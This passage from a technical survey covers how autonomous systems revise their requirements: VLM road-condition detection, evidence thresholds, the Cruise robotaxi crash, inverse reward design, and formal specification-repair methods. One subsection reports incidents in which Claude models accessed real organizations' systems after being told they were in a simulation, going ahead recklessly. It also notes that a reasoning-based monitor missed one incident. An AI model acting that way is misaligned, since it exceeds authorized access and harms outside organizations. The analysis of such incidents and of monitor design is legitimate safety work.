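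A VLM could also help a car recognize the edge of its operational design domain. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026), a study led by Volkswagen researchers, tested four models on 232 road and weather conditions, from lane markings to hail. The best model recognized 73% of them, which the researchers consider too few for a car to rely on the model alone. Better instructions raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 73%, but asking it to re-examine its answers lowered the score to 36%. Current models would probably do better, though a car may not have the computing power to run the largest ones.

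Whether a model misses real objects or reports objects that aren't there matters as much as how many mistakes it makes. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three older models could list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images from Boston. The models made at least one mistake in 71% to 92% of the images, and all three missed more real objects than they reported false ones. GPT-4o, for example, missed 2,123 real objects and reported 154 false ones.

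*Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) reports a similar pattern for weather. Its model recognized every snowy highway scene but labeled some rainy scenes as clear. If a car made the same mistake about the road surface, its friction estimate would be twice the true value and its operating limits would be too loose, as they would be if it missed an object.

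A second model can check the first one's answers, but the check may be no more reliable than the answers. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had one model answer five times about each image and another compare the answers for consistency. The check flagged 305 of 310 wrong answers but also 633 of 690 correct ones, so it did only slightly better than flagging answers at random.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect detection. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, detected road hazards with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They got their best result for roadworks by comparing "road work ahead" with "a road with nothing unusual". When they used "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard" instead, the detection score fell by 46%. A reviewer should therefore approve the prompt, and nobody should change it without a new test.

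Random test images can make a model look more reliable than it is. For *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) generated images of car interiors and had an algorithm repeatedly alter the scenes the model had described worst. At one threshold for serious errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 15% of the scenes from this search and 1.5% of random ones. The researchers then recreated 53 scenes in a real car. The system under test got the same details right or wrong in the real and simulated versions 89% of the time, so the failures were mostly not caused by the simulation.

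The method used on car interiors would also work for road scenes, which a system would use to set a following distance. An algorithm could search for combinations of light, surface and camera angle in which the model labels wet asphalt "dry". VLM-CASE's accuracy figure comes from a sample of ordinary conditions, and that kind of test missed most failures in the car interiors.

### Requiring more evidence to loosen a limit

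If a VLM misses hazards more often than it reports ones that aren't there, a label of "snow" is stronger evidence than a label of "dry". A wrong "dry" is also usually more harmful than a wrong "snow". Both are reasons to let the VLM tighten limits immediately but loosen them only with further evidence. VLM-CASE, however, lets a single new label move the limits either way.

The distinction between loosening and tightening limits follows from how harmful each mistake is. Suppose using dry-road limits on snow is 99 times as harmful as using snow limits on a dry road. The car should then use dry-road limits only if the odds of a dry road are at least 99 to 1. Suppose also that the VLM labels each surface correctly 95% of the time, so a "dry" label multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Starting from even odds, one "dry" label raises the odds to 19 to 1, which is below the threshold, and a second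 raises them to 361 to 1, which is above it. If the next label is "snow", the odds fall back to 19 to 1 and the car tightens its limits at once. With the same threshold for both changes, the car therefore needs two "dry" labels to loosen its limits but only one "snow" label to tighten them.

Waiting is much more dangerous when the car needs to tighten its limits than when it could loosen them. If the car needs three matching labels instead of one, it reacts 4 seconds later, after traveling another 100 meters at 25 meters per second. If it tightens late, it drives that distance on snow with dry-road limits, whereas loosening late only means keeping a longer gap than necessary.

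However, repeated readings add less information when their errors are correlated. The drone in *VLN on the Fly* (2026) accepts a destination from its VLM only after three consecutive predictions agree, each above a confidence threshold. If VLM-CASE's surface errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 5 million attempts. But if each wrong label made the next one wrong 90% of the time, the error rate would fall only from 0.57% for one reading to 0.46% for three.

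An independent sensor provides better evidence than another image. Software can estimate friction from how the tires grip and slip, but only for the surface already under the car, so it can't warn of snow ahead. It can still help confirm that the snow has ended, because the car can wait to loosen its requirements, but the car would still need the camera to check for more snow ahead.

CORE could apply the same principle by changing its voting rule. At present, a square with 100 unsafe points becomes safe once it has 100 safe ones. If 90% of a square's points had to be safe, this one would need 900 safe points, while a square with 100 safe points would become unsafe after only 12 unsafe ones. But ghost obstacles would appear more easily and last longer.

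However strong the evidence, the loosened limit must stay within its permitted range.

### When tightening is dangerous

A stricter requirement can be more dangerous than a looser one, as the 5-second limit was for the underwater vehicle in murky water. A system can tighten a requirement safely only if the new version still allows some safe behavior that the system can reach from its present state.

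VLM-CASE could break this condition if it labeled a dry road as snow. The wrong label lengthens the following distance, which is harmless, but it also caps braking at 2.0 m/s² when the tires could deliver 7.8. If a child ran into the road 60 meters ahead, a car at 25 meters per second could stop in 40 meters with full braking but would need 159 under the cap. A safer design would use the cautious friction value to choose speed and distance but let the anti-lock brakes use all the available grip in an emergency.

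Tightening a requirement suddenly can also put a system in violation of it. If a car is traveling at 25 meters per second when the label changes from dry to snow, the required gap grows by about 120 meters, which the car cannot open immediately. Braking hard to restore the gap could cause the car behind to crash. Driving 2 meters per second slower than the car ahead would add 120 meters in a minute. The new limit therefore needs a rule for how the car should move from the old gap to the new one.

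CORE has the same problem. Ravichandran and colleagues assume that an update never suddenly marks the robot's current position as unsafe. That assumption fails if a wet-floor sign comes into view only when the robot is already beside it, and the robot then needs a separate rule for leaving the area.

Stopping is the most drastic way to tighten a limit, and it has risks on a road. Ünal and colleagues warn that a false alarm could trigger an unnecessary fallback maneuver, which is hazardous in dense traffic. Greer and colleagues add that excessive caution can lead to rear-end collisions and deadlock at intersections.

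Greer and colleagues also found that requiring a little more evidence can prevent many false alarms. Their first detector raised an alarm if the image matched any of seven types of hazard, and it raised at least one in 66% of the videos of normal driving. When they also required a match with a general description of a hazard, that share fell to 30%, while the share of hazard videos with an alarm fell only from 96% to 92%. Both signals came from the same model, so an independent second signal might work better.

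The amount of evidence a system needs before tightening its requirements should therefore depend on the action that follows. Easing off the accelerator after one "snow" label does almost no harm, and the car can speed up again seconds later. Stopping in a motorway lane should require confirmation, unless the hazard is so close that waiting for another reading would be more dangerous than stopping.

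## Finding out whether the requirement, the system or the sensor is wrong

Suppose the hospital robot's monitor raises an alarm because late deliveries have risen from 2% to 10%. The robot could silence the alarm by extending its ten-minute limit to fifteen minutes. There are four possible causes, and only the last directly justifies changing the limit:

- **Sensor:** The robot's record of arrival times is wrong, and the meals are on time.
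- **System:** A worn motor makes the robot slower than its specification demands.
- **Domain assumption:** One of the hospital's two lifts has broken down.
- **Requirement:** The hospital has switched to insulated trays. They take longer to load but keep food hot for half an hour, so ten minutes is now stricter than it needs to be.

Four causes make six pairs, but three observations can separate them all.

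| Observation | Result | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Time some deliveries with a separate clock | If the meals are on time, the sensor is wrong. | Sensor from each of the other three |
| Run the robot in the conditions its designers assumed | If it is still slow, the system is wrong. | System from domain assumption and from requirement |
| Measure the temperature of late meals | If they are hot, the requirement is too strict. If they are cold, a domain assumption has failed. | Domain assumption from requirement |

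Before extending the limit because of a broken lift, the staff should check whether the robot could meet the old limit in some other way, such as by starting its rounds from another floor. If it can't, the requirement is impossible to meet in present conditions, and a longer limit makes sense until the lift works again. Methods for computing a revised requirement usually assume that the requirement is at fault, so the staff have to make this diagnosis first.

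When several conditions change at once, engineers can look for the cause of a failure by varying one at a time. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated car that must brake for pedestrians. With weather and clothing held fixed, the car consistently failed to detect children well enough to brake, while its detection of adults was fairly stable, so the problem was the pedestrian's size.

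They then tried several repairs. A larger detection model was 17% more accurate but 28% slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances. Training the original model on 1,000 labeled examples of children eliminated the collisions in normal weather. Another repair made the car brake gently when it was only 30% confident of a pedestrian and fully above 85%, which cut collisions with children from 100% of runs to 8%. None of these repairs changed the requirement to avoid pedestrians. If the car had weakened that requirement to "avoid adults", it would have passed its tests while still hitting children.

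Bennaceur and colleagues also set aside failures that occur outside the operational design domain, such as those in extreme fog. They kept failures in 50% fog because a car could plausibly encounter it. Someone other than the system should decide which conditions are in scope, since a system that can exclude conditions can reduce its recorded failures without improving.

### How likely an alarm is to be right

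Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real misfits are rare. Suppose 1% of checks involve a misfit, and a detector catches 95% of these but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other checks. In 10,000 checks, it catches 95 of the 100 misfits and raises 495 false alarms, so only 16% of its 590 alarms are real.

A second detector with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both alarms then go off for 90% (0.95²) of misfits, but for only 0.25% (0.05²) of the other checks, or about 25 in 9,900. When both go off, a misfit is 78% likely.

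Suppose both detectors use the same camera, and dirt on its lens sets off both at once. If dirt accounts for four-fifths of each detector's false alarms, both raise a false alarm together in about 4% of checks, so their agreement is weak evidence that the alarm is real.

| Alarm | Real misfits, per 10,000 checks | False alarms, per 10,000 checks | Chance of a misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 495 | 16% |
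| Two independent detectors | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two detectors, half of false alarms from a shared camera | 90 | 254 | 26% |
| Two detectors, four-fifths of false alarms from a shared camera | 90 | 397 | 19% |

Detectors can share a camera, a map, a clock or training data, so a designer needs to know what they have in common before counting their agreement as evidence.

The 1% base rate matters as much as the detectors. On a day when one check in five involves a real misfit, a single alarm makes a misfit 83% likely. Even a probability of 78%, or odds of 3.6 to 1, is too low for some decisions. The car on a possibly snowy road needed odds of 99 to 1 before it loosened its limits.

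### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 meters. Cruise (2024) published an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent of why the taxi moved again.

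According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software either pulled over after a collision or stayed where it was, depending on who was involved, how severe the collision seemed and where the impact was. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was low on the ground, and the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge.

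Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. As in the Warsaw landing, the software acted on an incorrect assessment of the situation.

One way to tell whether the rule or the reading was wrong is to correct the reading and apply the rule again. Here, the existing rule would have kept the car still if the reading had been "frontal impact", so by this test the reading was at fault. Cruise updated the subsystem that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise said a car with the update would have stayed still, but did not specify which of the two functions it had changed.

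Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that better detection is not enough. The robotaxi had recently tracked a pedestrian, lost track of her and then hit something, so it should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving. Instead, it was already pulling over by the time they connected. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

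Koopman's argument is persuasive because the rule relied on a domain assumption, that the software could tell a side impact from a frontal one. A requirement to stay still until someone has checked would protect people even when that assumption fails, though it would also block the lane for longer. It would also be hard to show on the road that better detection had solved the problem, because Cruise estimated that the flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven only a little over 5 million in total. So the requirement also needed to be strengthened.

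The car had evidence that contradicted its reading. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and a front wheel spun as her body resisted the car's motion. The car eventually stopped because its software detected a problem with the car's movement through the wheel sensors. Koopman notes that the software never detected that someone was trapped, and that the car might have driven up to 30 meters if the movement problem hadn't stopped it. Unexpected resistance just after a collision is a good reason to doubt that the path is clear, even though a wheel sensor can't identify a pedestrian.

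### When instructions contradict the evidence

An AI agent can also misread its surroundings because of what it has been told about them. In the evaluation runs mentioned earlier, Claude models accessed real organizations' systems after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July 2026 and attributed them mainly to this mistake, saying the models believed the real systems were part of the simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident and running further tests, Anthropic revised that explanation and concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly.

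Anthropic tested whether the evidence was clear enough to recognize. It took the outputs that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had received during its incident and showed them one at a time, without the context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, while the original model had clearly identified only about 1% as real during the incident. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question that the original model often didn't address. But the original model attributed 72% of the outputs to the simulation, so its failure to address the question explains only part of the gap.

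It would have been reasonable to discount the signs that the system was real to some extent, since the instructions were evidence too. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each sign is twice as likely if the system is real. After one sign, the odds are 500 to 1. After ten independent signs, they are about even. A model that explains away each sign separately never reaches even odds, however many signs there are.

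Anthropic also tested whether a correct belief would have changed the model's behavior by replaying parts of the run with stronger evidence that the environment was real. At the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, this evidence raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It mostly stopped only when told unambiguously that the system was real. The false premise therefore explains only part of what happened, and the model's own conduct was also at fault.

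Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized targeting the company, the model proceeded much less often. Mythos 5, by contrast, mostly continued until the evidence was beyond doubt. A monitor that detected only access to outside systems would not distinguish the two incidents.

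A monitor can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to detect. Anthropic tested one that read the models' reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Sharing the agent's reasoning has the same problem as sharing its camera, since one error can mislead both. The copies that saw only the outputs were more independent, which suggests giving a monitor the raw observations before it sees the agent's interpretation.

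### A stated objective as evidence

Instructions that are accurate for the situations their writers had in mind can be a poor guide elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behavior. It proposes that a robot treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations considered during design.

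"Inverse Reward Design" gives an example in which Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so she tests it on those. The robot later encounters lava. Alice would certainly want it to avoid lava, but her reward function has no penalty for that, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight into it.

The inference rests on an assumption about designers, which is that they tend to choose reward functions that produce good behavior in the test environment. In symbols:

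P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward earned by the behavior that the stated reward produces in the test environment, and the constant β measures how good the designer is at choosing reward functions. To calculate the true reward, multiply the number of squares of each terrain type that the robot crosses by that type's weight, then add the results. The robot crosses no lava squares in Alice's tests, so V is the same whatever weight she would give to lava. Her stated reward is therefore no evidence about that weight, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

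Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this inference with cautious planning. The robot considers a sample of reward functions that Alice might have meant and picks the route with the best worst-case score. Suppose the short route has 6 squares, 2 of them lava, and a detour has 10 squares of dirt. If every square carries a penalty of 1, the short route is better, with a total penalty of 6 against 10. But if the sample includes a reward function that raises the penalty for each lava square to 20, the short route's total could be 44, so the robot takes the detour. A robot that minimized the average penalty would take the detour only if it gave that reward function a probability above about 11%.

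The method also helps when sensors stop agreeing. In another simulation, two sensors always agreed during testing, and the stated reward happened to rely on one of them. Later, some lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot tended to avoid those squares and went to a target that both sensors recognized.

In a harder version, the robot had no category for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when its reward depended directly on those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the inference then worked from those labels. VLM-CASE, the simulated car with three road-surface labels, has a similar weakness. Once its model has labeled ice as "wet", the rest of the software can't detect that the surface is new.

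The conditions in which engineers tested a requirement give a clue about what caused a failure. If they tested a following distance of 2 seconds on dry and wet roads, a near-collision on a dry road suggests a problem with the brakes or the sensors. After a near-collision on ice, the requirement itself may be wrong, because the tests provide almost no evidence about ice. To use this clue, a system needs a record of the test conditions for each requirement.

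However, an unfamiliar situation is a reason for caution, not for weakening a requirement. Caution can also make the robot miss benefits, since the same robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be key to solving this problem. The robot's behaviour also depends on how caution is defined. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several options, including planning for the worst case and comparing each state with a reference point. If the reference point is the robot's starting position, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is, which is sensible next to lava but dangerous on a motorway.

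### Relaxing a heating requirement or correcting the model

*Agentic Generation and Evolution of Knowledge Models* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, June 2026) describes an AI agent, the Evolution Advisor, that would make this kind of diagnosis. Another part of the design compares how a system behaves with a model of how it should behave. When the two disagree, the Evolution Advisor looks for the cause and recommends what to change. The paper illustrates this with a worked example about a smart home, not an experiment.

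The home must keep the temperature between 20 and 26 °C whenever its heating and cooling are in automatic mode. In a test, a resident overrides the system and sets 28 °C, then cancels the override. The home returns to automatic mode with the room still at 28 °C, which violates the requirement at once. A logical reasoning tool traces the violation to canceling the override at that temperature, and the Evolution Advisor considers two repairs:

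- **Correct the system model:** Allow the resident to cancel the override only when the room is between 20 and 26 °C.
- **Relax the requirement:** Give the home up to 20 minutes in automatic mode to reach that range.

The Advisor chooses to relax the requirement on the grounds that the first repair would block legitimate requests from residents, that the home normally reaches the range within 15 to 20 minutes, and that applicable standards tolerate brief departures from it. But in an earlier walk-through of the same violation, Zhang and colleagues have the system recommend the first repair, so the violation alone evidently isn't enough to determine which response is right.

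The strongest argument for relaxing the requirement is that no heating or cooling system can bring a room from 28 to 26 °C instantly, so the requirement as written is impossible to meet after such an override. Blocking the cancellation would satisfy the formula, but only because the formula applies only in automatic mode. The room would be just as hot, and the resident could not return control to the system that could cool it.

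The evidence for 20 minutes is weaker because it comes from logs of how long the home usually takes, not how long it should take or could take with the system in good repair. If a failing compressor stretched the usual time to 40 minutes, the same method could propose a limit of 40, and the requirement would then hide the fault.

An engineer could time a newly serviced unit as it cools the room from 28 to 26 °C. If it took 8 minutes, the 20 minutes in the logs would point to a fault in the equipment. It would also help to know how long the residents can safely tolerate 28 °C, which may be much shorter for a newborn than for a healthy adult. If the serviced unit can cool the room within that time, a grace period is justified, and it should be longer than the cooling time but shorter than the time residents can safely tolerate. If it can't, the home needs better cooling or a lower limit on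 what residents may request, because a longer grace period would only conceal the danger.

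## Working out the revised requirement

Once a diagnosis has shown that a requirement should change, there are usually many possible replacements. If the underwater vehicle can't regain sight of the pipeline within 5 seconds, its software could allow 8 seconds, 15 or 500. Most methods look for the smallest change that solves the problem, because the original requirement presumably had a purpose and a small change is more likely to preserve it. But they measure the size of a change differently, so they can find different replacements.

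### Changing a number as little as possible

In the software that Chu and Garlan wrote for the underwater vehicle, the time limit is an unknown, T, between 5 and 15 seconds.

In principle, the software should weaken the requirement whenever the surroundings could make every possible response by the vehicle fail. It should strengthen the requirement again once the vehicle has an adequate response to anything that might happen around it. Checking this continuously would take too much computing, so the software waits for its event detector to report a designated event.

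After such an event, a solver chooses the value of T together with a sequence of actions. An environment model predicts where each sequence would take the vehicle, based on its position, speed and thrust and the estimated position of the pipe. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which the constraints are linear and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. In outline:

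minimize (robustness under the new limit − robustness under the current limit)

subject to three conditions: the predicted run follows from the model and the chosen actions, the run satisfies the new limit, and 5 ≤ T ≤ 15.

Suppose the vehicle is 25 meters from the pipe when the water turns murky, and the model allows it to approach at no more than 1.5 meters per second. After 5 seconds it is still 17.5 meters away. The formula requires a distance below 10 meters, so robustness under the original limit is 10 − 17.5 = −7.5. With a limit of T seconds, the vehicle can get as close as 25 − 1.5T meters, and robustness is

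10 − (25 − 1.5T) = 1.5T − 15

This reaches zero at T = 10, so the solver sets the limit at about 10 seconds, which weakens the requirement by 7.5 meters. A limit of 15 seconds would also work but would weaken it by 15 meters. When the water clears and the model allows 4 meters per second, the solver instead finds the greatest possible strengthening. The vehicle can now get within 5 meters of the pipe in 5 seconds, so the limit returns to 5 seconds.

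The solver minimizes the change to the requirement, not the danger to the vehicle, so the safety of the result depends on the environment model. If the model had no speed limit for murky water, a fast dive might still meet the 5-second limit, and the solver would then leave the requirement unchanged.

Chu and Garlan compared their software with TOMASys, an existing framework in which designers choose the responses beforehand. When a vehicle running TOMASys loses sight of the pipe, it always dives several meters. Over the 100 simulated scenarios, the vehicle that could revise its requirements inspected 86 meters of pipeline on average, while the one running TOMASys inspected 50. Its results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 37 meters, compared with 23 for TOMASys.

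Chu and Garlan attribute the improvement both to revising requirements and to planning new actions for each situation. They did not test the planner with fixed requirements, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from revision.

The calculation added 0.35 seconds to each control cycle on a desktop computer. The vehicle's controller runs every half second, so this was fast enough, but a slower processor or a more complicated requirement could make it too slow. In under 2% of cycles the solver found no solution, so the vehicle also needs a simple fallback. The model ignores water currents, though replanning every cycle limits the resulting error. Chu and Garlan do not recommend the method for safety-critical requirements such as collision avoidance, where no weakening is acceptable.

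### Repairing assumptions and guarantees

Some misfits can't be solved by changing a number. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, study controllers that a program generates automatically from two lists of formulas. The assumptions are domain assumptions, and the guarantees state what the controller must achieve. The generated controller is certain to satisfy only this statement:

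if all the assumptions hold, then all the guarantees hold

An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so once a single assumption fails, the controller satisfies its specification whatever it does. It may continue to work well, but the specification no longer requires it to meet any of the guarantees, even those unrelated to the failed assumption.

Their main example is an arbiter, a component that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection on a computer chip, called a bus. It has four guarantees:

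1. If device 1 requests the bus, it eventually gets access.
2. If device 2 requests the bus, it eventually gets access.
3. While the bus is locked, neither device has access.
4. The two devices never have access at the same time.

The only assumption is that the bus is never locked. The arbiter needs some assumption about locking, because if the bus stayed locked forever, the arbiter could not both grant a request and keep the devices off the bus.

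Suppose the bus does lock while neither device is requesting it. A 2023 method by Buckworth and colleagues responds by deleting the assumption and the third guarantee. The arbiter can still detect the lock, but it is no longer required to act on this and may give a device access to a locked bus. Georgescu and colleagues explain that the method stops at the first repair that works and does not consider some kinds of weaker assumption.

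They offer two milder repairs, each of which replaces the assumption and keeps all four guarantees:

- **Eventually unlocked:** The bus may lock, but it always unlocks again at some point.
- **Unlocked during access:** The bus is unlocked whenever a device has access to it.

With "eventually unlocked", the arbiter can make the devices wait. "Unlocked during access" is logically equivalent to the third guarantee, that neither device has access while the bus is locked, so this repair keeps the guarantee by assuming it is true. If the bus stays locked while a device waits, the arbiter could grant access anyway. On a plain reading of the "if" statement, this would make the assumption false and release the arbiter from all four guarantees. Before accepting a repaired assumption, a designer should check whether the system could make it false by its own actions.

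### Searching for the best logical repair

To find milder repairs automatically, Georgescu and colleagues weaken the violated formulas instead of deleting them. Their program can do this in three ways:

- It can narrow the condition under which a formula applies, for example from "when the water is high" to "when the water is high and there is no methane".
- It can add another acceptable outcome.
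- It can replace a demand that something be true now with a demand that it become true eventually. This turns "never locked" into "eventually unlocked".

The program first weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed behavior. It then checks whether any controller could meet the original guarantees under the new assumptions. If none could, it finds how the environment could force a controller to fail, and weakens the guarantees to allow the resulting behavior. It repeats this along every branch of the search. The search always ends, because a specification with a fixed set of true-or-false variables has only finitely many weaker versions, but in the worst case no guarantees are left.

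The program then ranks the repairs. If two repairs have the same assumptions, it prefers the one with stronger guarantees. If they have the same guarantees, it prefers the one with stronger assumptions, which are closer to the original.

The preference for stronger assumptions is controversial. Engineers usually want the weakest assumptions possible, because the system keeps its guarantees under more conditions. Georgescu and colleagues argue that one surprise gives little information about what else might happen. If the program relaxes an assumption a long way in one direction and the next surprise comes from another, allowing for both might mean giving up a guarantee that a more cautious first repair would have preserved.

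In the arbiter example, this caution makes the guarantees easier to lose. The program's final repair assumes that the bus always unlocks eventually and that it locks only when neither device is requesting or using it. This fits the observed event closely. But if the bus next locked while a device was waiting, the second assumption would fail, and all four guarantees would lapse until someone repaired the specification again. An arbiter that assumed only that the bus always unlocks eventually would keep all four.

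Georgescu and colleagues tested the program on five small specifications and compared it with a method that only deletes formulas.

| Case study | Candidate specifications found | Result of deleting formulas | Result of weakening formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | 831 | Loses one guarantee | Keeps all guarantees |
| Lift | 21 | Keeps all guarantees | Keeps all guarantees |
| One traffic light | 12 | Loses one guarantee | Keeps all guarantees |
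| Two traffic lights | 21 | Keeps all guarantees | Keeps all guarantees |
| Mine pump | 4,571 | Loses one guarantee | Weakens one guarantee |

By their own ranking, weakening gave a better repair than deletion in all five cases. In the lift and the system with two traffic lights, the only advantage was that the assumption stayed closer to the original.

The searches were large for such small problems. The program went through more than 4,500 candidates for the mine pump, which has only three variables. Georgescu and colleagues give no running times, but they say the search takes too long for a system to use while it is running. They suggest that engineers predict likely failures and compute the repairs in advance. The result would resemble the ambulance-dispatch scripts, in which every replacement requirement exists before deployment.

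A language model might shorten the search by suggesting promising repairs, as in INPROVF (2025). Its suggestions come with no guarantee, so a formal tool still has to confirm that some controller can satisfy the new specification. The tool would check only the logic of the repair, not whether people would want it.

### Extending one time limit until it always holds

The search becomes much simpler if only one number may change. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that changes a single time limit, and proves that the algorithm finds the smallest sufficient change.

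The engineer supplies a model of the degraded system and a requirement, and specifies which time limit to adjust. A model checker, a program that searches a model for violations, then looks for a run that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, the algorithm extends the limit just far enough for that run to comply, and the model checker searches again. The process ends when the model checker finds no violations, or when it finds a run that would break the requirement under any time limit.

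The algorithm extends the limit only when a run of the model makes it necessary, so the final limit is the shortest possible. Any shorter limit would fail on at least one of those runs. If a requirement says that something must stay true for a period, the algorithm shortens the period instead.

Andrew and colleagues demonstrate this on a model of a robot that leaves its base to look for food and must return to rest within 3 time units. The model checker immediately found a run in which the robot alternated forever between scanning its surroundings and moving toward food. The algorithm therefore reported that no time limit would work. This exposed a mistake in the model, which had left out the battery. Andrew and colleagues added a monitor that sends the robot home when its charge is low. The algorithm then extended the limit from 3 to 20 in four rounds, and the model checker confirmed that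 20 was enough.

This result covers every run of the model, whereas Chu and Garlan's solver covers only the run that its environment model predicts. The result still depends on the model being accurate, since a real robot with a worn motor might need 25 time units. The model checker also searches for violations only up to a length the engineer chooses, so a search that is too short could miss one.

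The algorithm calculates what a system can achieve, which may be less than people should accept. Andrew and colleagues give the example of a hospital ventilator that regulations require to run for 120 minutes after a power failure. A degraded ventilator might manage only 90. Engineers need to know how large the shortfall is, but calculating it doesn't make 90 minutes acceptable. If the designer had set a permitted range beforehand, the engineers could reject any result below its minimum.

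Many requirements don't have a suitable time limit. Andrew and colleagues examined 419 requirements from eight projects and found 124 that their method could weaken. All 42 requirements for an aircraft engine controller were unsuitable. Some requirements must hold at all times, so extending a deadline makes no sense, while others require only that something happen eventually and have no deadline to extend. The method is meant for engineers who are still designing a system and want to know how its timing would worsen if parts degraded.

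### Fitting a requirement to recorded behavior

When engineers lack a model that a solver or model checker can analyze, they can work from recordings of the system's behavior. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for requirements in Simulink, a widely used tool for modeling and simulating machines. The program takes a set of recorded runs and a requirement that some of them violate, and looks for a similar requirement that they all satisfy.

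One of their examples is a car with an automatic transmission. The requirement says that when the throttle is between 0 and 100% and the brake torque between 0 and 325, engine speed must not exceed 4,650 revolutions per minute. In one recorded run, the engine passes that limit after about 6 seconds and reaches 4,765. There are at least two ways to make the requirement fit:

- **Raise the limit:** Allow up to 4,800 revolutions per minute.
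- **Narrow the condition:** Keep the limit at 4,650, but don't apply it when the throttle has been above 96.3% for the last 2.56 seconds.

Narrowing the condition appears to preserve the original limit, but it does so by exempting exactly the period in which the engine broke it. A requirement can fit every recording this way and still say nothing about the moments that matter. Babikian and colleagues therefore judge each repair by four criteria besides whether it fits:

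- **Closeness to the recorded behavior:** A limit of 4,750 says more about an engine that stays just below it than a limit of 46,500 does.
- **Similarity to the original:** The program counts how many symbols it would have to add, remove or replace to turn one requirement into the other.
- **Sense:** The requirement must not be true by definition, such as "throttle equals throttle", or compare incompatible quantities, such as engine speed and throttle percentage.
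- **Use of the condition:** The condition must hold at some point in the recordings, because otherwise the requirement never applies.

These criteria can conflict, since the requirement most similar to the original is the original itself, which the recordings violate. The program therefore uses an evolutionary search. It starts with the original requirement and some random ones, repeatedly combines and alters them, and keeps those that offer the best tradeoffs.

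Babikian and colleagues tested seven versions of the program on 12 requirements for six systems, with 100 recorded runs per system. The most productive version returned 972 candidates. Of these, 557 fitted all the recordings, and 267 also made sense. Similarity to the original also helped the search. When the researchers removed that criterion from another version, the share of candidates that fitted the recordings fell from 58% to 35%.

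An expert then reviewed the ten highest-ranked repairs for each system and found fewer useful ones when the program favored small edits. The expert judged 38 of 60 repairs useful when the program ranked them mainly by similarity to the original, and 47 of 60 when it ranked them mainly by how well they described the recorded behavior. The standard for usefulness was low, because the expert rejected only requirements that were always true or that fixed a variable at a single value.

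A small edit can change a requirement more than it appears to. In one case, the original requirement limited engine speed during the first 10 seconds, whatever the brake torque. A repair that passed replaced "Time ≤ 10" with "Brake ≤ 10", so the limit now applies at any time, but only when the brake torque is at most 10. The new requirement covers situations that the original did not and leaves out others that it did.

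Babikian and colleagues assume that engineers have already decided to change the requirement rather than the system. The revised requirement is sound only if that decision was right. If the engine runs too fast because of a defect, a limit of 4,800 hides the defect, just as the grace period could have hidden one in the smart home.

Human labels can supply some of the judgment that recordings lack. AutoSpec (June 2026) uses these labels to revise safety rules for AI agents. A log might show that an agent sent a customer's file to an outside address, but only a person who knows the circumstances can say whether it should have. Labels don't settle what the rule should be in situations that nobody has labeled.

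### What each method needs and guarantees

Of the four methods with detailed results, only Chu and Garlan's has worked out revisions during operation, and that was in a simulator.

| Method | Inputs | What the result guarantees | Speed | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Garlan | A formula with a permitted range, and an environment model | The new limit is achievable in the run that the model predicts | About 0.35 seconds per control cycle | How far the limit may change, and which actions are dangerous |
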